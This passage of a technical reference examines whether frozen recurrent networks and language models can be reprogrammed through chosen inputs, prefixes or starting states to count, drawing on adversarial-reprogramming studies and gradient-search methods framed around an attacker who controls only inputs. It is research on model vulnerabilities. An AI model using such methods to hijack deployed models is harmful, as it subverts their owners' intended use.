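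Some inputs disrupt this estimate. The pair @@ marks positions in "diffs", files that list changes to code. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to @@, and inserting it into ordinary text shifted their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings in one prompt where the model originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most had a moderate effect and usually left a line break as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these looked like code or separators.

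This experiment shows that an input can disrupt an internal count, but the researchers did not find an input that changes the count by exactly one. They set particular counts by editing activations, which an attacker who controls only the inputs cannot do. A transformer is also a poor fit for the 2018 suggestion because it has no stored counter for an input to increment.

The curve may not extend far beyond familiar line lengths either. In a similar experiment, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to the character counts. For the base model, R² (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks, so a larger model isn't necessarily a better candidate.

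### Linear recurrent networks

Several recent language models combine attention with linear recurrent layers. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, compare three such designs: xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM; Mamba-2; and Gated DeltaNet. Some of the researchers also helped to develop xLSTM. They write the three updates in a common form, with a forget gate f and an input gate i. If an input repeatedly writes the value v to the same place in memory, the stored number s changes as follows:

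- xLSTM's linear layer: s_t = f s_{t-1} + i v, with separate gates
- Mamba-2: s_t = f s_{t-1} + i v, with linked gates
- Gated DeltaNet: s_t = f (1 − i) s_{t-1} + i v

In xLSTM, f can be close to 1 while i is large enough to add something, so the stored number can keep growing. In Mamba-2, the formulas in the paper imply that f = e^(−a·i), where a is a constant learned in training, so writing more also makes the network forget more. If a is 1 and i is 0.1, then f is about 0.905, and s can never exceed about 1.05v. If a is 0.001, the limit is about 1,000v, so the smallest values of a are the best place to start looking for a counter in a frozen Mamba-2. Gated DeltaNet replaces old content when it writes to the same place again, so with f = 1, s approaches v and stays there however often the input repeats.

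Hartl and colleagues therefore expected Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet to have trouble with counting. They trained the models on sequences of length 128 and tested them on sequences of up to 2,048. Majority is another counting task, and parity is the task of determining whether a number of symbols is odd or even. "Linear xLSTM" has only linear layers. In "mixed xLSTM", half the layers are linear, and the other half have gates that also depend on the previous state. "Signed" Gated DeltaNet allows negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update stretches or shrinks the state along a direction.

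| Model | aⁿbⁿ, length 2,048 | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, length 2,048 | Majority, length 2,048 | Parity, length 128 | Parity, length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear xLSTM | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.763 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Mixed xLSTM | 0.834 | 0.716 | 0.742 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.241 | 0.443 | 0.366 | 0.352 | 0.012 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.820 | 0.322 | 0.268 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Signed Gated DeltaNet | 0.983 | 0.233 | 0.317 | 1.000 | 0.472 |

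At length 128, all five models scored 1.000 on aⁿbⁿ, so a test at the training length would have missed the differences. The results mostly fit the expectation, but signed Gated DeltaNet did best on aⁿbⁿ and then failed on the other two counting tasks. Success on aⁿbⁿ alone is therefore weak evidence of a general counter. (Guessing a single odd-or-even answer would score about 0.5, so the parity scores near zero suggest that a sequence had to be right at many positions.)

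In a linear layer, tracking parity calls for an eigenvalue near −1 so that the state can flip, while counting calls for one near +1 so that the state keeps its old value. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) explains that Mamba cannot track parity because its update matrix is real and diagonal and has no negative eigenvalues. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists DeltaNet and RWKV-7 among newer linear networks that can track such changes of state. In DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues let the state alternate between two values.

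*MIRA* (2026) writes RWKV-7's update matrix as diag(w) − diag(a)κκᵀ, where w and a are vectors with entries between 0 and 1 and κ is a unit vector. It follows that all the eigenvalues are real and none is larger than the largest entry of w, so RWKV-7 always has some leak. For a single stored number, the matrix reduces to w − a, which can be close to 1 or to −1. RWKV-7 can therefore hold a count in one place and a parity bit in another, if its gates take suitable values.

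### Testing a candidate with one repeated input

An architecture that can count may still have been trained to weights that don't. A cheap first test is to feed a frozen network the same input many times:

1. Start from the zero state, and later also from states that follow ordinary inputs.
2. Feed in one input, say, 1,000 times, and record every number in the state.
3. Plot each number, and also its change from one step to the next.
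4. Do the same for other inputs. If the network reads text, this can include every token in its vocabulary.

The recording has to include stored numbers that the network does not output. For example, one type of xLSTM layer outputs c/n, where c and n are two stored numbers. If every input adds 1 to both, both hold the count, but the output is always 1.

Most plots will resemble one of these simple cases, each starting from 0:

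| Behaviour | Example of an update | First values | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | h + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Saturation | the smaller of h + 0.3 and 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 | 1, then 0 at the limit |
| Fixed point | 0.5h + 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 0.5 |
| Cycle | 1 − h | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −1 |

A number that grows by a steady amount is the most promising. The experimenter should then look for inputs that leave it unchanged, and for one that lowers it by the same amount.

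Saturation and a fixed point both end in a flat line, but the early steps usually differ. Under saturation, the steps are nearly equal until the number reaches its limit, and below that limit it may be a usable counter. On the way to a fixed point, the leak typically shrinks the steps by the same factor each time. The tanh unit with steps of 0.01 is in between, since its steps are nearly equal at first and then get steadily smaller.

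A cycle can also store a count, up to its length. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) uses cycles as the memory of a learning system. If one input advances a cycle of 3 states and a cycle of 4 states together, the pair goes through 12 combinations before it repeats. Cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states distinguish 2,310 counts with 28 units. However, a weighted sum of the state would not generally give the count, so the experimenter would have to justify a more complicated readout. Counting down would also need an input that runs all the cycles backwards.

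When a plot shows steady growth, the next step is to look for an eigenvalue near 1. Let S(h, p) be the state that follows h after input p. If p adds the same vector d at every count, then S(h + k·d, p) = h + (k + 1)·d for every k. Treating k as continuous and differentiating both sides gives

J d = d

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. An ideal counter therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the corresponding direction is the one in which the count moves. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) cites earlier work that links the eigenvalues of linear recurrent networks to how their states decay and behave in the long run. In an LSTM whose gates hardly respond to the state, the eigenvalues for the cell state are close to the forget gates, so the search can start with cells whose forget gate is nearly 1.

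The experimenter should calculate J at several points along the plotted path, because the eigenvalue can change as the count grows. For the tanh unit, the eigenvalue is almost 1 near zero and about 0.91 where the unit levels off. If the eigenvalue is 1 and the state doesn't move, the input preserves the stored number, so it could serve as a "do nothing" instruction. An eigenvalue above 1 makes the steps grow.

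A finite test cannot show what a network will do after the test ends. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that, with unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide for every network of their type whether it ever settles from a given starting state. A real network has finitely many states, so it must eventually settle or repeat, but this can take far longer than any experiment. The experimenter should therefore repeat the input for at least as many steps as the longest program they intend to try.

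## Searching for the input by gradient descent

The repeated-input test can only try inputs the experimenter already has, such as the tokens in a vocabulary. If none of them moves a stored number in equal steps, another vector still might. Gradient descent, the usual method for training a network's weights, can search for such a vector. During training, a computer calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. To search for an input program, the computer adjusts the input in the same way and leaves the weights fixed.

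### The procedure

Suppose an experimenter wants an input p that means "add one" and an input m that means "subtract one".

1. Fix the weights of the trained network.
2. Choose the form of the input program. Here p and m are two free vectors, which start at random values or at inputs that looked promising in the repeated-input test.
3. Draw a random series of additions and subtractions, feed the network p or m at each step, and record the states h_1 to h_T.
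4. Compare the readout with the true count n_t at every step. If the readout is a weighted sum w·h + c, the total error is L = Σ_t (w·h_t + c − n_t)².
5. Send the error back through the sequence to p and m, and adjust them.
6. Repeat with new series until the error stops falling. Then test p and m on longer sequences without changing them again.

Step 5 uses backpropagation through time. Let δ_t be the vector of derivatives of L with respect to the state h_t, including the effect of h_t on all later states. The computer starts at the last step and works backwards:

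δ_t = 2(w·h_t + c − n_t) w + J_{t+1}ᵀ δ_{t+1}

J_{t+1} is the matrix of derivatives of the state h_{t+1} with respect to h_t, and at the last step the second term is zero. If B_t holds the derivatives of h_t with respect to the input at step t, the gradient for "add one" is

∂L/∂p = Σ B_tᵀ δ_t, summed over the steps at which the network read p

The computer then replaces p with p − η ∂L/∂p, where η, the learning rate, is a small number, and updates m in the same way. The sum covers every step that used p, so the updates tend to move p towards an input that works at all the counts in the series. If a change to p would lower the loss at a count of 3 and raise it equally at 30, the two contributions cancel.

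The choice of series matters too. After 50 additions and subtractions in random order, the count is on average only about 6 away from where it started. Series drawn this way will rarely reach a count of 30, so the experimenter should include long runs of additions.

The zero test needs a third input, z, for which the target output is 1 when the count is zero and 0 otherwise. The test must also leave the count unchanged, so a second error term penalizes any change in it.

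### Four forms of input program

The simplest form is an offset, a vector θ that the attacker adds to every input. In a recurrent network this turns U x_t into U x_t + Uθ, which has the same effect as adding Uθ to the bias b. This could be useful in an LSTM. If a forget gate's sigmoid receives 2.2, the gate is 0.90 and the cell loses a tenth of its value at each step. An offset that raises 2.2 to 5.2 brings the gate to 0.995. But the offset is the same at every step, so the data inputs still have to signal when to count up or down.

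A prefix is a short run of chosen inputs that comes before the data. It affects later outputs only through the hidden state, so choosing a prefix amounts to choosing a starting state. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (2024) proves this for S4, a linear recurrent layer with fixed matrices, by showing that for every prefix, some starting state gives the same outputs. In *State-offset Tuning*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) write the prefix's contribution to the state after t further steps as A^t h_prefix, where A is the layer's recurrent matrix. It doesn't depend on the data, and it fades if all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

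A prefix could do more in an LSTM, because the state helps to set the gates. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on aⁿbaⁿ switched from counting up to counting down at the b, and a prefix might trigger the same switch. But a prefix ends before the data begins, so it cannot serve as the "add one" instruction that a program uses repeatedly.

Free input vectors, like p and m above, match the definition of an instruction input most directly. The experiment closest in form is by Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They froze a two-layer transformer with random weights and used gradient descent to train only the vectors that represent its inputs and the layer that turns its final activations into an answer. One task was to decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced. Median accuracy over ten runs was 100%, even when they trained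 only the token vectors and the output layer. These had 8,192 parameters in total, while about 25 million others stayed frozen.

Checking parentheses resembles counting up and down with a test for zero, but a transformer can look back at the whole string, so it doesn't have to carry a count from step to step. The test strings were also no longer than the strings used in the search. Zhong and Andreas fully trained the LSTMs they used for comparison, so they didn't test a frozen LSTM.

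The fourth form, the remapping of tokens, suits an attacker who can send text to a network but cannot insert arbitrary vectors. Free vectors are better for testing whether a network can count at all, because they include every token's vector.

### Offsets for image classifiers

Elsayed and colleagues used an offset. Their six networks sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The input program was

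P = tanh(W ∘ M)

W holds the numbers to search for. M is a mask that is 0 in the centre of the image, where the small picture goes, and 1 everywhere else. The tanh keeps each value between −1 and 1, the range of the networks' normal inputs. The network receives X + P, where X is the small picture on a blank background. If y is the right answer to the new task and g(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, the search minimises

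−log Prob(g(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. The second penalises large values in W to reduce overfitting. In the square-counting task, the small picture was 36 × 36 pixels and the whole image 299 × 299, which left 264,315 numbers to choose.

The other tasks used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In one version of the digit task, Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels so that the digits no longer looked like images of anything. The table gives the accuracy on test pictures:

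| Network | Counting squares | MNIST | Shuffled MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 97.09% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 97.15% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 96.83% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 96.91% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 96.78% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 97.17% | 58.58% |

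The digit programs did about as well on test pictures as on the pictures used in the search, so they had not simply memorised answers. The shuffled digits are the most encouraging result for making a text network count, because they suggest that the new data need not resemble the network's training data. The same search on untrained networks usually gave much lower accuracy, so training still mattered.

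Despite its name, the square-counting task is classification. The network receives all the squares at once and picks one of ten labels. It keeps no state between inputs, and the program contains no operation for adding one. If the network received three squares in one image and a fourth in the next, its second answer would be 1. An image with 11 squares would need an eleventh label and a new search. A running counter has to update a stored number as each item arrives, which this experiment doesn't test.

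### Remapped tokens for LSTMs

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* applied the method to trained LSTMs. The remapping looks at five tokens of the new text at a time. Each combination of a token and a place in this window has its own list of scores, with one score for every token in the network's vocabulary. To choose the token at position i, the program adds up the five lists for the tokens around that position and turns the total into probabilities:

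π_i = softmax(θ[0, t_{i+2}] + θ[1, t_{i+1}] + θ[2, t_i] + θ[3, t_{i−1}] + θ[4, t_{i−2}])

Here t_i is the token at position i of the new text, and θ is the table of scores that the search adjusts. Turning surnames written in an alphabet of 66 characters into text for a network with a vocabulary of 1,205 words requires a table of 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 scores.

Gradient descent needs small changes, but a network reads either one word or another. The paper gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. During the search, the network receives a mixture of all the words in its vocabulary, in which word n has the weight

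g^n = exp((log π^n + r^n)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π^j + r^j)/τ)

The r's are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. They make the word with the largest weight a random draw from π. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight is spread across the words. Without the random numbers, two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 get weights of about 0.51 and 0.49 at τ = 10, and about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The search starts at a high temperature, so that it can use the gradient to compare many words, and then lowers the temperature until the mixture is almost a single word.

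The LSTMs had learned to sort questions by topic, surnames by language, or film reviews by sentiment. The last column gives the accuracy of an LSTM trained directly on the new task.

| Original task | New task | Frozen LSTM with remapped input | LSTM trained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames, 5 languages | 97.03% | 99.88% |
| Questions | Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 87.50% | 87.25% |
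| Surnames, 18 languages | Questions | 95.23% | 96.70% |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 84.75% | 87.25% |
| Film reviews | Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 88.25% | 87.25% |

When the attacker could see only the network's chosen label, a reinforcement learning version reached 69% to 83% on the same five pairs.

These results show that a search can find input programs for trained recurrent networks. They are weaker evidence about counting, partly because the map itself does some of the classification. An average surname in the five-language set has 6.5 letters, so a window of five covers most of it. A small classifier with the same window did worse than the remapped networks, which suggests that the LSTMs also contributed. But accuracy fell sharply with a window of one token, which a fair counting test requires because the same symbol must always become the same input.

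The texts that the programs produced also suggest that the programs translated clues in the input into words the network had already learned to classify, which is a simpler explanation than a new algorithm. In examples from a convolutional network trained on questions, Portuguese surnames became strings containing the word "Who", which the network labelled as questions about people. None of the new tasks required the network to keep a number exact over a long sequence, since the surnames, questions and tweets averaged between 6 and 12 tokens.

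In *Cross-Domain Adversarial Reprogramming of a Recurrent Neural Network*, Proca, Banburski and Poggio (2020) describe an attempt to turn a recurrent text classifier into an image classifier. They chose a recurrent network as "a prototypical example of a Turing universal network". Only the abstract appears to be public, and it doesn't give the accuracy, the details of the network or the form of the input program, so it shows little more than that they made the attempt.

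The best-documented switch between kinds of data goes the other way. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) used image classifiers, not a recurrent network, to classify text and DNA sequences. Their program gives each token its own square patch of pixels and places the patches side by side in one image. A token gets the same patch wherever it occurs, as a fair counting test would require, but the classifier again receives the whole sequence at once.

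### Tuning frozen recurrent language models

More recently, researchers have tuned prefixes and starting states for frozen recurrent language models, mainly because this takes fewer resources than retraining the weights. Kang and colleagues compared several methods on a small Mamba model using Spider, a test of turning English questions into database queries. Learned vectors placed before the text gave 43.6% accuracy, learned prefixes in every layer gave 39.7%, and tuning the starting state directly gave 51.8%. This fits the argument that a prefix can do no more than set the starting state.

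The paper's own method, a state offset, reached 57.4%. It adds a learned constant to the state each time a layer computes its output, so the effect does not fade. The paper shows that this is equivalent to moving learned tokens to the end of the sequence again at every step. But the constant never enters the stored state, so although it can change how a count appears in the layer's output and what later layers receive, it cannot increase the count that the layer holds.

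*S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) describes a search over only the starting states of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. The search used about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. On 84 other problems from the same test, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 48.8% to 72.2%. The starting state's direct influence, measured by how much it changed the model's predictions, decayed along the prompt to 0.03% by the last token. Even so, 23 of 27 solutions that went from wrong to right differed from the original answer at the first character.

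Each character a model writes influences the next, so a small push can have a large effect on its output. A counter cannot rely on this amplification. If a starting count of 12 faded as the starting state did here, the program would soon be using the wrong number. But Young measured the decay on ordinary prompts, and inputs chosen to keep the gates open might preserve a number for longer.

In the experiment closest to counting, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) trained an LSTM to predict coin flips, with a new coin of unknown bias for each sequence of 100. After n flips with k heads, the best possible estimate of the chance of another head is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the network has to track something equivalent to two counts. Most of the variation in its state did follow the number of flips so far and the ratio of heads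 to tails.

They then froze the LSTM and searched for a prefix of six inputs that would make it predict a single coin with a bias of 0.2. The network would normally reach the ideal state for this only after a very long sequence. After 1 head in 6 flips, the best estimate of the bias is 0.25, and one more head moves it to 0.33. After 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the best estimate is 0.201, and one more head barely changes it. Six real flips cannot supply that much evidence. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible sequences of six flips, and none made the LSTM optimal.

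Gradient descent succeeded when it searched for six free vectors. The search used sequences of 50 flips, and performance was only slightly worse on sequences of 200. The vectors had to be free in the 128-dimensional space where the network represents its tokens, because vectors with only two free numbers each, the size of an ordinary input, were not enough.

This suggests that free vectors can push a trained LSTM's state much further along a count-like direction than real tokens can, but it does not show that one vector can push it by the same amount every time. No prefix made the LSTM optimal for a mixture of two coins, one with a bias of 0.2 and one with 0.8. Lengthening the soft prefix to 25 vectors did not help, but retraining all the weights did. According to Genewein and colleagues, evidence normally leads a predictor trained on coins of every bias towards a single bias, so no sequence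 of flips leaves it undecided between exactly two.

None of these experiments tests whether a frozen network can be made to count. As of December 2026, the central proposal of 2018 remains untested, since nobody appears to have published an experiment, successful or not, that looks for "add one", "subtract one" and zero-test inputs in a recurrent network trained for an ordinary task.

### How the search can fail

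The error signal may fade before it reaches the early inputs, because each step of the backward calculation multiplies δ by the transpose of J. If a forget gate is 0.5, the sigmoid's value at zero, the signal shrinks to about a millionth of its size over 20 steps. At 0.9, half a percent remains after 50 steps. The stored value shrinks by the same factors going forward, so a direction that can hold a count also carries the error back well. The difficulty comes at the start of the search, when p and m may still be closing gates that need to be open. A nearly closed gate responds little to changes in its input. At a gate value of 0.001, the slope of the sigmoid is also about 0.001.

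It helps to begin with sequences of two or three steps and lengthen them gradually, to start from many different inputs, and to measure the error at every step instead of only at the end. Signals can also grow too large, since an eigenvalue of 1.1 multiplies them by nearly 14,000 over 100 steps. Genewein and colleagues limited the size of the gradient to prevent sudden jumps.

If the search for an "add one" input still fails, that does not prove that the network has none. Elsayed and colleagues similarly could not tell whether their lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a limit on what an offset can do or from the difficulty of finding a good one.

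A search can also find an input that counts correctly at the training lengths but fails on longer sequences. Suppose a network loses 1% of its state at each step, so that h_t = 0.99 h_{t−1} + p, and the experimenter searches for p using up to ten additions from zero. The total squared error is smallest at p ≈ 1.035. This input makes each early step slightly too large, which compensates for the leak later. The rounded readout is correct for all ten additions and remains correct up to 14. At 15 it gives 14, after 50 additions it gives 41, and it can never exceed 103. Training on longer sequences would change the best p but would not remove the leak.

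Genewein and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they tuned prefixes for an untrained transformer. Its predictions were nearly optimal up to the tuning length of 50 and then quickly got worse, whereas the trained networks still predicted well at a length of 200.

Finally, the search may find vectors that match no real token. This doesn't matter if the network reads sound or sensor data, or if the experimenter only wants to know what the network's state can do. An attacker who can send only text has to replace each vector with a token, and the nearest token may affect the network differently. Suppose the token nearest p adds 0.93 and the token nearest m subtracts 1.08. After ten additions and ten subtractions, the count is −1.5 instead of 0.

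The Gumbel-softmax relaxation reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Suppose one token adds 3 to a counter and another subtracts 1. In a linear network, an equal mixture of the two adds exactly 1, so the search may settle on it while the temperature is high. As the temperature falls, the program has to use one token or the other, and neither adds 1.

To find a single token, the experimenter can skip gradient descent and test the whole vocabulary, which takes 50,000 short runs for 50,000 tokens. A two-token instruction has 2.5 billion possibilities, so for longer blocks a gradient search may be the only practical way to narrow down the candidates, despite its relaxations and false solutions.

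## Working out the inputs from the network's equations

An LSTM's equations determine what each instruction input must do to the gates, so an experimenter doesn't have to rely on a search alone. The following example, derived for this reference rather than taken from a published experiment, works this out for a single cell.

The closest published constructions set the weights instead of the inputs. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes a hand-built LSTM in which each *a* adds 1 to a number in the cell state and each *b* subtracts 1. It handled every string aⁿbⁿ up to n = 1,500. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) uses a hand-built one-cell LSTM to decide whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s.

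### The conditions for each instruction

Let c be the number stored in the chosen cell. Its update is again

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

If the network's previous output h_{t−1} is zero, the gates and the candidate depend only on the current input x:

- forget gate: f = σ(u_f·x + b_f)
- input gate: i = σ(u_i·x + b_i)
- candidate value: g = tanh(u_g·x + b_g)

Here u_f, u_i and u_g are the cell's rows of the weight matrices U_f, U_i and U_g, and the b's are its biases.

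Counting needs the forget and input gates near 1 and a candidate near +1 or −1. Leaving the count unchanged ("hold") needs the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0. The sigmoid is 0.99 at 4.6 and 0.01 at −4.6, and tanh is 0.96 at 1.95, so an input that just meets the following conditions gives a forget gate of 0.99 and steps of about 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.95.

| Instruction | u_f·x + b_f | u_i·x + b_i | u_g·x + b_g | Sum entering each cell's output gate |
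|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | at least 4.6 | at least 4.6 | at least 1.95 | at most −4.6 |
| Subtract one | at least 4.6 | at least 4.6 | at most −1.95 | at most −4.6 |
| Hold | at least 4.6 | at most −4.6 | near 0 | at most −4.6 |

All of these are linear conditions on x.

The last column keeps h close to zero so the count does not disturb the gates. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the output gate for a similar reason, to protect other units from stored contents that are currently irrelevant. Suppose the output gate is open, the count is 2, and the cell's output feeds back into its own forget gate with a weight of −1. The output is about 0.96, so the sum entering the forget gate drops from 4.6 to 3.64 and the leak rises from 1% to 2.6%. At a count of zero, the leak would still be 1%. If the output gate is at 0.01 instead, the sum changes by less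 than 0.01 at any count.

The other cells' output gates have to be closed too, because those cells' outputs also feed into the counter's gates. In a network of 64 cells with recurrent weights of up to 0.5, outputs of up to 0.01 can shift a sum by as much as 0.32, so the conditions need a margin of that size. Lan and colleagues avoided the problem by setting all the recurrent weights to zero, which an attacker cannot do.

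In LSTMs with peephole connections, closing the output gates does not isolate the count, because the gates still receive the cell state directly (*On the Initialization of Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, 2019). *Working Memory Connections for LSTM* (2021) adds that the cell state may grow in proportion to the number of steps. With a peephole weight of −0.1, a stored value of 50 would lower the forget gate's sum from 4.6 to −0.4, and the gate's value from 0.99 to 0.40.

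The experimenter can make the steps up and down the same size by replacing the inequalities for the candidate with equations that set the sums to exactly 1.95 and −1.95, and by giving the input gate the same sum in both instructions.

"Hold" needs a candidate near zero because a gate at 0.01 still lets a little of the candidate through. With a candidate of 1, a hundred holds would raise an empty counter to 0.63, more than half a step.

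### Whether suitable inputs exist

In a network with d cells, an "add one" input must meet d + 3 conditions, one for each output gate and three for the counter cell. If the experimenter can choose all k numbers in the input vector and the d + 3 rows of weights are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, the experimenter can solve a system of linear equations to find an input that produces any desired set of sums. The rows can be linearly independent only if k is at least d + 3.

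The smallest LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* had 64 cells. It read 87 different characters, each as a vector of 87 numbers with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. An experimenter who could insert any vector of this length could choose all 87 numbers to meet 67 conditions.

When there are more conditions than numbers, a solution may still exist. It is enough to find a direction that pushes every sum the right way, because a longer vector in that direction eventually passes every threshold, whatever the biases are. If the N rows pointed in random directions, the probability that such a direction exists would be

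P = 2^(−(N−1)) × Σ C(N−1, j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

where C(N−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from N − 1. P is 1 when N is at most k, and exactly one half when N is 2k. Karpathy and colleagues also trained LSTMs with 128 and 256 cells on the same characters. For 128 cells the formula gives more than 99.9%, and for 256 cells less than one in ten million.

These figures are only a rough guide, because trained weights are not random. Biases that already close the output gates make the task easier, and an attacker can leave a gate open if that cell hardly affects the counter. But the difficulty grows with the size of the network relative to its input. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical design with 400 numbers per word and 1,150 cells in the first layer, which would mean 1,153 conditions.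 The counter would also have to be in the first layer, because the input reaches later layers only through the first layer's outputs.

If a suitable direction exists, a long vector can also remove the leak. Doubling the forget gate's sum from 4.6 to 9.2 raises the gate from 0.99 to 0.9999. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) estimate that a sigmoid saturates at a sum of about ln(1/ε), where ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the computer can represent. In 32-bit arithmetic this is about 16, and slightly beyond it the gate rounds to exactly 1. Lan and colleagues used sums of 127 in their hand-built network to prevent any leak.

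An attacker limited to a fixed vocabulary cannot lengthen a vector or change its direction, because each token has one fixed vector. Suppose that half of a 10,000-word vocabulary pushes any given sum the right way, independently of the other sums. About 625 words would then meet all four conditions on the counter cell's three sums and its own output gate. Each further output gate halves that number, so after ten more gates fewer than one word is expected to remain. Any word that did remain would be certain only to give the sums the right signs, and their sizes might fall well short of 4.6.

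The attacker can repeat this search for every cell in the layer and for blocks of several tokens. On ordinary text, Karpathy and colleagues found no cell whose output gate was consistently open or closed, so ordinary inputs do move the output gates. But this doesn't mean that some single character closes all of them at once.

### How far a leaky counter can count

The original LSTM had no leak, because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used a fixed weight of 1 to carry the stored value forward. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), later designers replaced this weight with the forget gate so that a cell could discard information that was no longer useful. An attacker whose inputs cannot bring that gate all the way to 1 has to count with a cell that leaks.

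Take f = 0.99 and a step of a = 0.95. Starting from zero, n additions give

c = a(1 + f + f² + … + f^(n−1)) = a(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) = 95(1 − 0.99ⁿ)

Ten additions give about 9.1 instead of 9.5, and 100 give about 60 instead of 95. The value cannot exceed 95, because at 95 the leak removes 0.95 per step, as much as an addition contributes.

If n subtractions follow, they multiply the stored value by fⁿ and contribute −a(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) of their own. The result is

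fⁿ × a(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) − a(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) = −a(1 − fⁿ)²/(1 − f)

It is below zero because the additions came first and have had longer to leak away.

| n | After n additions | The same without a leak | After n additions and n subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.82 | 2.85 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 6.45 | 6.65 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 7.34 | 7.60 | −0.57 |
| 10 | 9.08 | 9.50 | −0.87 |
| 100 | 60.2 | 95.0 | −38.2 |

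A zero test with a margin of half a step, or 0.475, therefore works for n = 7 and fails from n = 8. Treating every negative value as zero does not help. After 8 additions and 7 subtractions the count should be 1, but the stored value is 0.39, which passes the zero test one subtraction too early.

Smaller subtractions cannot fully compensate either. If each one contributes −0.9405, one addition followed by one subtraction gives exactly zero, but eight additions followed by eight subtractions leave −0.49. This agrees with a theorem in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, which states that a linear network with one stored number can count exactly only if its recurrent weight is 1 and its steps are equal and opposite. The proof compares the strings (()) and ()(), which must both end at zero. With steps a and b and a recurrent weight U, this requires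 b − a = U(b − a), so U must be 1 unless the two steps are the same.

A simple rule gives the largest leak that a counter can tolerate. Since 1 − fⁿ is at most n(1 − f), the error after n additions and n subtractions is at most an²(1 − f). This is less than half a step, a/2, whenever

1 − f < 1/(2n²)

The step size cancels out. For n = 100, the leak must be below 0.00005, so the forget gate must be above 0.99995 and its sum above about 9.9. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) writes the forget gate of a cell with a timescale of τ steps as (τ − 1)/τ. Its leak is then 1/τ, so the rule becomes τ > 2n². Counting to 100 and back takes 200 steps but requires a timescale of 20,000 steps.

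The next table gives the largest n for which the exact error stays below half a step.

| Forget gate | Sum entering the gate | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 0.9987 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 0.99995 | 9.9 | 100 |

The first row uses a forget-gate bias of 1, a common setting at the start of training. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculate that this bias gives a cell a memory of only about 3.7 steps. The gate value of 0.9987 comes from *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018), which describes an initialization meant for dependencies of up to 784 steps. Even a cell with that gate value could count only to 20 and back.

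Karpathy and colleagues classed a gate as saturated if it was above 0.9, and called cells whose forget gates were almost always in that range "nearly perfect integrators". A cell whose forget gate stayed at 0.9 could count only to 2 and back, so an experimenter needs to know the gate values to several decimal places. In the networks Mahto and colleagues designed, 80% of the second layer's cells had timescales below 20 steps, which corresponds to a count of about 3, although the longest timescales ran into the thousands. These values describe the gates under their biases or on ordinary text, and a well-chosen instruction input can raise them.

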